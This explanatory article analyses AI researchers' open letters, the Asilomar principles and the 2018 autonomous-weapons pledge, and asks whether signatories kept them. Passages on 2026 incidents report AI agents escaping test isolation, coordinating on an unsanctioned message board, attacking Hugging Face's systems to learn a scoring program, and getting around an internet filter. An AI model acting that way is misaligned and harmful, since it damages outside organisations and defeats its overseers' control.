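# Public pledges and open letters signed by AI researchers, and whether the signatories kept to them

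## What is a researchers' pledge, and how does it differ from a petition?

A researchers' pledge is a public text in which scientists promise to do or not do something in their own work. It is one kind of open letter, meaning any text published with a list of signatories. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have signed many open letters since 2015. Some concern weapons, and others concern how fast the field should move or what AI companies' staff may say in public. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, organised several of the best known: a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, and a March 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More recently, employees of the frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models, such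 as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have also written open letters.

Journalists and organisers use the names for these texts loosely. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) called it a statement, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) called it a petition. The choice of word matters for judging whether signatories kept to what they signed, because most AI open letters contain no promise from their signatories.

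### Who must act, and what would count as a breach

Three questions sort the texts. Who must act? What act do the signatories name? And what would count as a breach, meaning conduct by a signatory that the text rules out? The answers separate five kinds of text:

- In a *petition*, signatories ask someone else to act. The act can be quite specific, such as a law or a treaty, but if it never happens the failure belongs to the addressee. A signatory has nothing to breach.
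- In a *statement*, signatories declare a belief and name no act that anyone must do.
- A *set of principles* is a list of norms for a field, usually phrased with "should" and often with no indication of who must see to it. Whether anyone can breach a principle depends on how precise it is and on whether the signatory controls the thing it concerns.
- In a *self-binding pledge*, signatories promise to do, or not to do, something themselves. Here a breach is possible, and the wording decides what it would look like.
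- A *conditional commitment* is a promise that takes effect only if others act or a stated event occurs. An observer has to establish first that the condition came about and then that the signatory failed to act. If the condition never comes about, the promise is neither kept nor broken.

A single document can contain both pledges and petitions, so it is more useful to classify each sentence than the whole document. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, June 2024) is a petition in that it makes four demands of AI companies about the freedom of staff to raise concerns. But the fourth demand includes a conditional commitment. Once an adequate anonymous channel for reporting risks exists, the signatories "accept that concerns should be raised through such a process initially". A signatory who went to the newspapers first would break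 that commitment only if such a channel were available to them.

### Two examples from the wording

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) declares that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. Its signatories call on governments to create norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Noting that these are currently absent, they promise that they themselves "will neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. They also invite companies, policymakers and other individuals to join them.

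The promise is clear on each question. The signatories, "we", commit to abstain, and the two verbs in the promise each apply to four activities. An engineer who signed and then wrote the targeting software for a weapon that selects and attacks people without human intervention would be in breach, and the wording seems to offer no defence.

The signatories did make a promise, but its limits are less clear. The pledge does not define "support", which may or may not include investing in a manufacturer, or staying in an unrelated job at a company that sells to one. It describes the weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", so a system in which a person approves each strike seems to fall outside the promise, however quickly the person approves. Because the pledge mentions the absence of laws, it is also uncertain whether the promise would lapse if governments passed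 some.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The whole text is one sentence, which calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed. They included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Time observed that the most powerful leaders of the AI companies had not signed the pause letter two months earlier.

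This sentence does not specify who must act or what they must do. Its grammatical subject is an activity, "mitigating", with no person or institution attached, and the signatories do not name any act that would make the risk a "global priority". A breach is therefore very hard to construct. If a signatory's company had begun training a much larger model the next morning, the signatory could have replied, without contradicting the sentence, that safety research needs such models or that a less careful competitor would have built one anyway. Two of the signatories acted very differently, and the text is equally consistent with what each did. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, had just left Google and begun warning about the technology, while Hassabis went on running Google DeepMind.

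The organisers left out policy on purpose. They wrote that they wanted to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge of how many experts take the severe risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Fortune that in a longer text the main message can get lost and "people might object to small details". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for signatories such as Altman and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because it avoided concrete actions that could limit their later options. He does not support this inference with anything either of them said. Altman publicly complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". On either account, the one-sentence statement commits its signatories only to a belief.

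### Two later appeals

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 text on superintelligence has "statement" in its title but is a petition when judged by the three questions. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should last until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably. They do not say who should impose the prohibition, though in practice only governments could. The two conditions govern when the ban may end, and no signatory promises anything under them, so they do not make the text a conditional commitment.

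In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety compared this text with earlier ones: the 2023 extinction statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, the pause letter demanded a specific policy on a clear timetable, and the new text combined a broad coalition with a call for action. The newsletter also reported the main objection, from Dean Ball and others, that the signatories gave no details on how to implement a moratorium and understated how difficult it would be. Scott Alexander and others answered that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. There is also no agreed line between superintelligence and merely very capable AI, so even if the text had included a promise not to work on superintelligence, an observer could not easily tell whether a signatory had broken it.

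A year later came *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), dated October 2026. AI models had broken out of poorly isolated test environments at several companies and compromised the systems of outside organisations. The signatories, largely academics, made three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt high-assurance containment at once, and should begin by "airgapping" them, which means disconnecting them from the internet.
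- An international body should standardise safe ways of giving such models more access, and should keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations must report those failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

This petition is more precise than the superintelligence text, at least in its first recommendation, which has a specific addressee and requests a specific action. The second is vaguer about who must act. Infobae pointed out that the signatories did not settle who would run the body, who would fund it or how companies would be made to report. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the scientists considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient, and that their letter came about a month after six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

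Reuters also noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign. LeCun has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risk. The scientists make a fairly similar point in the letter, writing that one can see the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". So it is hard to tell from a missing signature which part of a text a person rejects.

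### The main documents compared

The last two letters are by employees. In "We Will Not Be Divided", from early 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to keep refusing Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. "Pacing the Frontier", as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

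| Document | Date | Signatories | Who must act | Type | Can anyone test for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons letter | July 2015 | Thousands | Governments | Petition | No |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | Thousands | Mostly the field at large | Set of principles | For a few principles |
| Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | June 2018 | 5,218, per the Future of Life Institute | The signatories; also governments | Self-binding pledge with a petition | Yes |
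| Pause letter | March 2023 | Tens of thousands | AI laboratories, failing them governments | Petition | No |
| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | More than 350 at release, per Roose | Nobody named | Statement | No |
| A Right to Warn | June 2024 | 13, of whom 6 anonymous | AI companies | Petition with one conditional commitment | Only for the conditional part |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | 134,015, per the Future of Life Institute | Governments, by implication | Petition | No |
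| We Will Not Be Divided | Early 2026 | Nearly 900 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Petition | No |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | 1,324 by 2 August, per Willison | US government | Petition | No |
| Letter on AI and cybersecurity | October 2026 | 420 in an early count, later 499 | Organisations that build, deploy or test cyber-capable models; governments | Petition | No |

Only the 2018 document has an unconditional promise by the signatories at its centre.

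### Four verdicts, and why they are hard to reach

The test gives one of four verdicts on each signatory. The verdict is *kept* if the person promised something definite and outsiders can see that their conduct matched it. It is *broken* if the public record shows conduct that the wording rules out. It is *disputed* if the conduct is known but informed people disagree about whether the wording covers it, as they might over "support" in the weapons pledge. It is *untestable* if the text contains no promise or outsiders cannot see what the signatory did. An untestable verdict implies no criticism of the person.

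The absence of a known breach is weak evidence that a pledge was kept. Few of the 5,218 signatories of the weapons pledge have careers that anyone follows closely, and an engineer on a classified project would leave little public trace. For most signatories, it is therefore impossible to test whether they kept the pledge. A petition's success or failure also doesn't show how its signatories behaved, because a government may ignore a request even if everyone who signed it acted as they asked others to.

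One difficulty is that an individual's conduct differs from an employer's. Both organisations and individuals could sign the 2018 pledge. A company that signed made a promise about its own business, but a researcher who signed promised only for themselves, and their employer may later take a military contract that they never work on. Employees sometimes make this distinction explicit. Fortune (2026) reported that staff of rival companies signed, in a personal capacity, a court filing supporting Anthropic in its legal fight over military use of AI. The distinction is much less clear for a chief executive. Altman is listed on the extinction statement as "CEO, OpenAI", and much of what OpenAI does is also his own conduct.

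The lists of signatories also cause problems because organisers often leave them open. The Decoder reported more than 1,000 names when the superintelligence statement came out, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter gave over 50,000, and the Institute's later total is 134,015. The count for the containment letter went from 420 to 463 in a report by dpa-AFX, and to 499 in InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Sources also differ on the date of the superintelligence statement. The Institute lists it under 22 September 2025, while Fortune (2025) covered it as a new letter on 22 October.

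This kind of growth matters especially for a pledge, because a promise binds people from the day they make it. The Institute gives a single publication date for the 2018 pledge and has kept a sign-up form on the page, so readers cannot tell from the list whether someone signed before or after taking a particular job.

Checks on identity vary too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact. Many signatories of other statements withhold their names. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures on "We Will Not Be Divided" at an early stage, about half of them anonymous. A GitHub user's copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list, made on launch day, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*,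 2026). Anonymity may protect an employee from retaliation, but it also prevents anyone from comparing the signature with what the employee did next.

Someone who signs a petition asking a government to restrain everybody has not promised to exercise restraint alone. A person can support a higher tax rate without donating to the treasury, and few people would call that a broken promise. At most, signing creates a duty not to work against the request and to comply if it is granted. "Pacing the Frontier" shows how weak this duty can be. According to Axios, its signatories explicitly acknowledge that no individual laboratory can realistically slow down alone, so a signatory who carries on with the work is acting as one would expect from the text.

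### The case that a petition does bind

Many people reject this narrow reading, and their argument is reasonable. Readers treat a signature as evidence about the signatory. The extinction statement depended on this, since its organisers wanted the public to learn how many experts "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously". People who take a risk seriously ordinarily act accordingly. If the signatories had acted as though the risk did not exist, the list would have misled the public, who could fairly have complained even though the signatories had promised nothing.

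Critics already judge companies in this way. In August 2026 OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter whose signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. SiliconANGLE quoted a critic, Gallagher, who said that a developer that issues such a warning while shipping more capable models invites a cynical reading, "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, has likewise reported that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" and, separately, that even the industry's leaders in safety are retreating from prior commitments. It seems right to separate these findings, because conduct that lags behind a company's rhetoric gives the public a reason to doubt its sincerity but doesn't show that it went back on its word, which is a different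 charge and needs different evidence.

The expectation is also vaguer than a promise. Hinton and Hassabis signed the same sentence and then did very different things, and a reader could call one of them inconsistent only by assuming what a worried person ought to do. Some people believe that careful developers should stay at the front of the field, while others believe that nobody should build these systems.

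The expectation is strongest where the signatory can already do what the petition requests. thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". These frontier companies can slow their own work without the US government, but they cannot slow anyone else's, and the competitive pressure that Axios described is a real answer to the charge of inconsistency. That answer is weaker for airgapping, because a professor who signed the October 2026 letter and tests cyber-capable models in a university laboratory could disconnect them immediately, without waiting for an international body or a rival to act.

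## Did the signatories of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles follow them?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 norms for the development of AI, which the Future of Life Institute drew up at a conference in California in January 2017. Nobody can tell whether the signatories complied with most of them, because they don't specify who must act or what conduct would count as a failure. A few are precise enough to compare with events, and the signatories' record on those is mixed up to late 2026. The principle on self-improving AI seemed remote in 2017, but it is now relevant to work that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on.

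### How the conference chose the principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The Institute's staff compiled a long list of views from existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, then looked for overlaps. Attendees answered a survey before the meeting, and the staff revised the list heavily in response. At the conference, small groups discussed the draft, wrote new principles, improved old ones and in several cases left competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles in the final list had the support of at least 90% of them.

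According to IIIM, an Icelandic AI research institute whose director attended, the 150 participants included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company. With that many participants, sixteen objectors could block a principle. Anything specific enough to constrain one group of attendees would probably have failed, so the approval threshold favoured wording that few people could object to.

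Signatories also interpreted the same wording differently. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a signatory and computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Institute that he agreed with it but that it "bothers" him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job loss. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for that.

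### Who signed

GeekWire counted more than 800 signatories in January 2017, and Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 soon afterwards. The total is now 5,720. A California resolution, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), divides the signatories into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. So fewer than a third worked in the field, and many of the rest, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, had no AI systems to which the principles could apply.

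Some signatories had a great deal of control over such systems. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Hassabis, Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, and reports endorsements from research leaders at OpenAI, Facebook and Apple. Hassabis ran DeepMind when he signed and still runs it. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The announcement does not list Sam Altman or Dario Amodei among the prominent signatories. The conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic since 2017 is therefore better evidence of whether the field followed the principles than of whether any particular signatory did.

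### Which principles can anyone test?

Nineteen of the 23 principles use "should" and three use "must". The other, number 9, states that designers and builders of advanced AI "are stakeholders" in its moral implications. Only number 5 has developers as its grammatical subject and directs them to do something. The table sorts the principles by what an outside observer would need to find a violation.

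| What an observer would need | Principles (with their numbers) | Why a finding is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts of a particular case | Research funding (2), failure transparency (7), judicial transparency (8), personal privacy (12) | Companies and courts hold most of the records |
| An agreed threshold as well as the facts | Race avoidance (5), safety (6), value alignment (10), liberty and privacy (13), human control (16), AI arms race (18), capability caution (19), risks (21), recursive self-improvement (22) | People disagree about words such as "strict", "unreasonably" and "corner-cutting" |
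| A definition of failure, which the wording lacks | Research goal (1), science-policy link (3), research culture (4), responsibility (9), human values (11), shared benefit (14), shared prosperity (15), non-subversion (17), importance (20), common good (23) | Almost any conduct is compatible with the aim |

Even the more testable principles have gaps. Under principle 12, people should be able to access and control "the data they generate". Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, point out that this leaves out data that others collect about them, so a company could comply while building detailed profiles of its users. They also ask what would count as the "healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers that principle 3 requires, given that conflict has a proper place in policymaking.

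Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who took part in the conference, defended the looseness of the principles. The first says that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence", and he told Gizmodo that "we hope people will interpret it in many ways". He mainly wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools. This is a reasonable aim for a first attempt, but it makes compliance very hard to assess, because a developer can think about the consequences and then carry on as before.

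Under principle 20, people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". The Institute, which organised the conference, cited this principle in the pause letter of March 2023 and complained that this level of planning was not happening.

### Failure transparency (principle 7)

One of the principles is that "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." The 2026 security incidents are a useful test of this, because the harm was plain and several organisations investigated it. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical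 Report* (August 2026).

In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

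Investigators could therefore explain why the agents acted as they did, at least in terms of what the agents wrote and did. METR hedged this explanation, and an account drawn from messages does not explain what happened inside the neural networks. The explanation also depended on OpenAI keeping records and letting outsiders examine them. Other cases took longer to become public. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

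None of this clearly breaches principle 7, which requires only that an explanation be "possible", not that anyone find it quickly or publish it. An early critique, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, noted that many internet services are free because clients pay to embed persuasive messages in them, and warned that the same business model could give future AI companions great power over their users' opinions. Nobody would investigate such influence as an accident, because the system would be working as its owners intended. Developers would instead have to disclose its purpose and methods beforehand, which principle 7 does not require because it applies only after something has gone wrong.

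### Race avoidance (principle 5)

Principle 5, titled "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A team can comply with this and still race, as long as it works with its competitors to keep safety standards up.

The companies have cooperated to some extent. In 2017 Aguirre pointed to the Partnership on AI, an industry group, and hoped the benefits of taking part would offset the competitive disadvantage of sharing information. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Musk, an Asilomar signatory, posted "Dario is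 right".

But the people best placed to judge this cooperation seem to find it inadequate. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 appeal for US government help. They would have had less reason to ask if cooperation between their companies were already enough to control the pace. Five months earlier, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

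Whether anyone cut corners is harder to establish. The phrase suggests knowingly falling below a proper standard, but the companies attributed the 2026 breaches to mistakes in setting up tests. The academics who called the breaches an irresponsible lapse in standard practice were applying an ordinary cybersecurity standard that predates these models. Informed people can disagree about whether such a lapse counts as corner-cutting, so the verdict here is *disputed*.

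### An arms race in autonomous weapons (principle 18)

The signatories endorsed the principle that an "arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided," but none of them controlled whether states and their suppliers would start one. A signatory who never worked on weapons could not prevent a race, and one who designed them could argue that a single project did not amount to a race.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought the arms race had begun before he signed. He told the Future of Life Institute that it was "happening amongst militaries around the world already", and he expected the early weapons to be too crude to tell combatants from civilians. Stefano Ermon of Stanford said in an interview that he did not want his own contributions to the field to harm people or be used to develop weapons. His statement is close to a pledge about his own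 conduct, but the principle contains no such commitment. The Institute's 2018 weapons pledge does, so it is a better test of what individuals did.

Principle 18 has not led to a treaty. In late September 2026 the Institute reported that ministers and UN officials at a New York forum cosponsored by six governments were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding instrument that November. This shows that governments had not agreed to legal limits, but not that an arms race was under way. The wording of principle 18 gives no grounds for blaming any signatory for the lack of a treaty.

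### Self-improving systems (principle 22)

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better system, which in turn helps build a better one. Under principle 22, systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This is one of the few principles that use the word "must", and events since 2017 have changed its significance more than that of any other principle.

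Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had produced over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it made these ratings with its own models, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

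OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that works under human direction and completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These figures don't show that either company has removed people from the process. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of unpublished academic papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both sets of results. Even when agents write most of the code, people may still decide which experiments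 to run.

A company could argue that the principle does not apply to its models, because a model like Claude is "designed" as a general-purpose product and people decide what goes into the next version. That argument is weaker than it was. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and OpenAI has made automated AI research an explicit goal with a date. It seems hard to set that goal and also claim that one's systems fall outside the principle.

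The companies describe two kinds of control. The first is human oversight of the research. Anthropic says that people supervise the work Claude leads, and OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". The second is stopping when something goes wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

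Whether these measures are "strict" depends on what the word means. If a strict regime must reliably contain the system, OpenAI fell short in September, only weeks after it had tightened its controls. If a strict regime is one in which a developer halts valuable work as soon as a control fails, OpenAI's record is rather better, since it gave up training time and later shelved a planned model release. The drafters did not choose between these readings or name anyone to do so. At present the companies decide what controls are sufficient, and the public learns about those controls mostly from the companies. Controls exist and some have failed, but the 2017 text contains no standard for judging whether the principle has been met, so this too is *disputed*.

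### What California's resolutions required

In 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly, introduced a resolution endorsing the principles. He told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed them, and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. These names helped to persuade the politicians, and the state Senate adopted the resolution by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). The Institute then added the legislature to its own list of endorsers, and the vote became another reason to take the signatures seriously.

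The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy, but imposes no duty on any developer.

A second resolution followed in 2023. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called it "virtually identical" to the first and found the principles as relevant as ever, although the years between had been "several lifetimes" in technology. CalMatters' *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) shows that the committee put the resolution forward for the consent calendar, the list of uncontroversial business. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0.

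The Senate probably never adopted the resolution. The last step listed in *ACR 96* (2023), a record from the legislative tracker Plural, is a referral to the Senate's judiciary committee on 23 August 2023, although AGORA labels the measure as enacted in November 2024. Adoption by the Senate would have made little practical difference, because the resolution's only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to its author.

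### The borrowed name

The conference took place at the site of a 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) after a voluntary moratorium. Blue and Hogan argue that the Institute borrowed the authority of that meeting and repeated its main fault, letting the people developing a technology set the terms on which everyone else discusses it. The 2017 conference was by invitation. The public could read the results but had no part in setting the agenda, and prominent critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender neither attended nor signed. Blue and Hogan give the attendance as over 1,000, far above other accounts, although the smaller figure would support their argument better.

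They also argue that the comparison with the 1975 meeting makes the 2017 one look better than it should. The biologists were mostly publicly funded and discussed laboratory hazards they understood, whereas many people at the AI conference had money at stake. Paul Berg, who led the 1975 effort, warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for this approach. Within about a year, the US National Institutes of Health also turned the biologists' recommendations into guidelines for research funding, but no funder enforced the AI principles in this way.

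The break-ins of 2026 weaken part of the critique. Blue and Hogan regard the focus on catastrophic risk as a distraction from documented harms, and describe the dangers discussed in 2017 as abstract and largely unknown. Loss of control over AI systems is now itself a documented harm, though still far from a catastrophe. The drafters also did not ignore existing problems, since GeekWire connected principle 8, on judicial decisions, with the controversy over racial and gender bias in sentencing software. The objection about who attended still stands, because it does not depend on which risks turn out to be real.

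*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out a list separate from the 2017 principles, following a conference at the same site in April 2026. More than 100 experts took part in the deliberations, but the conference secretariat adopted the list.

Defenders of the 2017 principles usually say they were a shared vocabulary for a young field, not a promise, and there is good evidence for this. The Institute said the conference was meant to find out whether the AI community had a "shared vision", and it published the signatories' comments "to start the discussion". Blue and Hogan call the principles a voluntary commitment by the signatories, but the signatories do not commit to anything in the text. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called the meeting a standard-setting exercise for a field with "no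 cohesive identity".

Lin also thought that norms could change behaviour without legal penalties. He told Gizmodo that the United States had never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but abided by it anyway, because the consequences of breaking so strong a norm would be too serious. His example is weaker now, because the United States approved sending such mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Still, norms can have some effect while they last, and the Asilomar list gave people shared terms for making complaints, which the Institute itself used in the pause letter.

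If signing meant only that a person found the vocabulary useful, then Musk and Hassabis broke no promise by building competing laboratories. However, it would also mean that a legislator who cited the names of industry leaders had much weaker support than he thought.

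## Did the signatories of the 2018 pledge stay clear of autonomous weapons?

Nobody has shown publicly that a prominent signatory of the 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge later worked on a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself. However, several signatories held senior positions in companies that agreed to let the US military use their AI models for any lawful purpose. Whether they broke the pledge depends on what counts as "support", and informed people disagree.

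### What the signatories promised

The Future of Life Institute launched the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, at a large AI research conference. The initial signatories were 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and more than 160 companies and organisations from 36, according to Conn (2018), *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. By August 2026 the total on the institute's website was 5,218. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons at any stage, from development to use.

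On a narrow reading, participating means working on a particular weapon, and supporting means knowingly helping that project in some other way, such as financing it or selling it a component. The launch announcement favours this reading. Its title describes the signatories as promising "not to develop" the weapons, and Conn's definition of them excludes the human-controlled drones of the time and systems that only defend against other weapons.

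On a broad reading, a signatory supports autonomous weapons by doing anything that foreseeably makes them easier to build or use. This could include training a general-purpose AI model that an army is free to use in a weapon. The wording offers some evidence for this reading, because "support" must cover something that "participate in" does not, and because the promise extends to the weapons' use. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, also wanted to "stigmatize" the abuse of AI, and a stigma is stronger if people stay well away from what is stigmatized.

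The drafters probably did not have general-purpose models in mind. Language models were not yet commercial products in 2018, and someone worried about killer robots would have pictured a company designing one.

### Signatories with no known conflict

Most signatories have no reported connection to military AI contracts. Conn's list of notable names includes University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation (which runs technology competitions), the European and Swedish AI associations, the British MP Alex Sobel, and Toby Walsh, who helped organise the pledge. Coverage of the 2026 contracts doesn't link any of them to autonomous weapons.

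Clearpath Robotics, which makes mobile robots, is a more informative case than a professional association because its promise ruled out business it might plausibly have taken. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy said at the launch that the spread of these weapons endangered the citizens of every country. Nothing in the same coverage suggests that the company changed course, but few reporters follow a robot maker's customers closely. A university is even harder to assess, because it has thousands of researchers and the pledge doesn't specify which of them the university's signature covers.

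The better-known people discussed below attracted attention because their companies sell AI to governments. They are not a representative sample, so their record cannot be used to estimate how many of the 5,218 signatories kept their word.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The conflict began when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, changed its terms for buying AI. It had used Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the department insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

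Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, drawing on a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Such a clause lets the customer do whatever the law allows and prevents the supplier from adding its own prohibitions. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that he accept these terms by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

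Amodei refused the demand but remained willing to work with the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies, and that his company had been the first frontier laboratory to put its models on the government's classified networks. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported him as saying that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand because the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses.

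The Pentagon denied that it wanted either of them. According to Common Dreams, its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who could rule out the weapons than about the weapons themselves.

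On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth named the company a supply-chain risk. The government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. A formal determination followed on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days.

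OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said the agreement protected the same two limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. OpenAI also said it kept full control over its "safety stack", the filters and other measures that restrict what its models will do.

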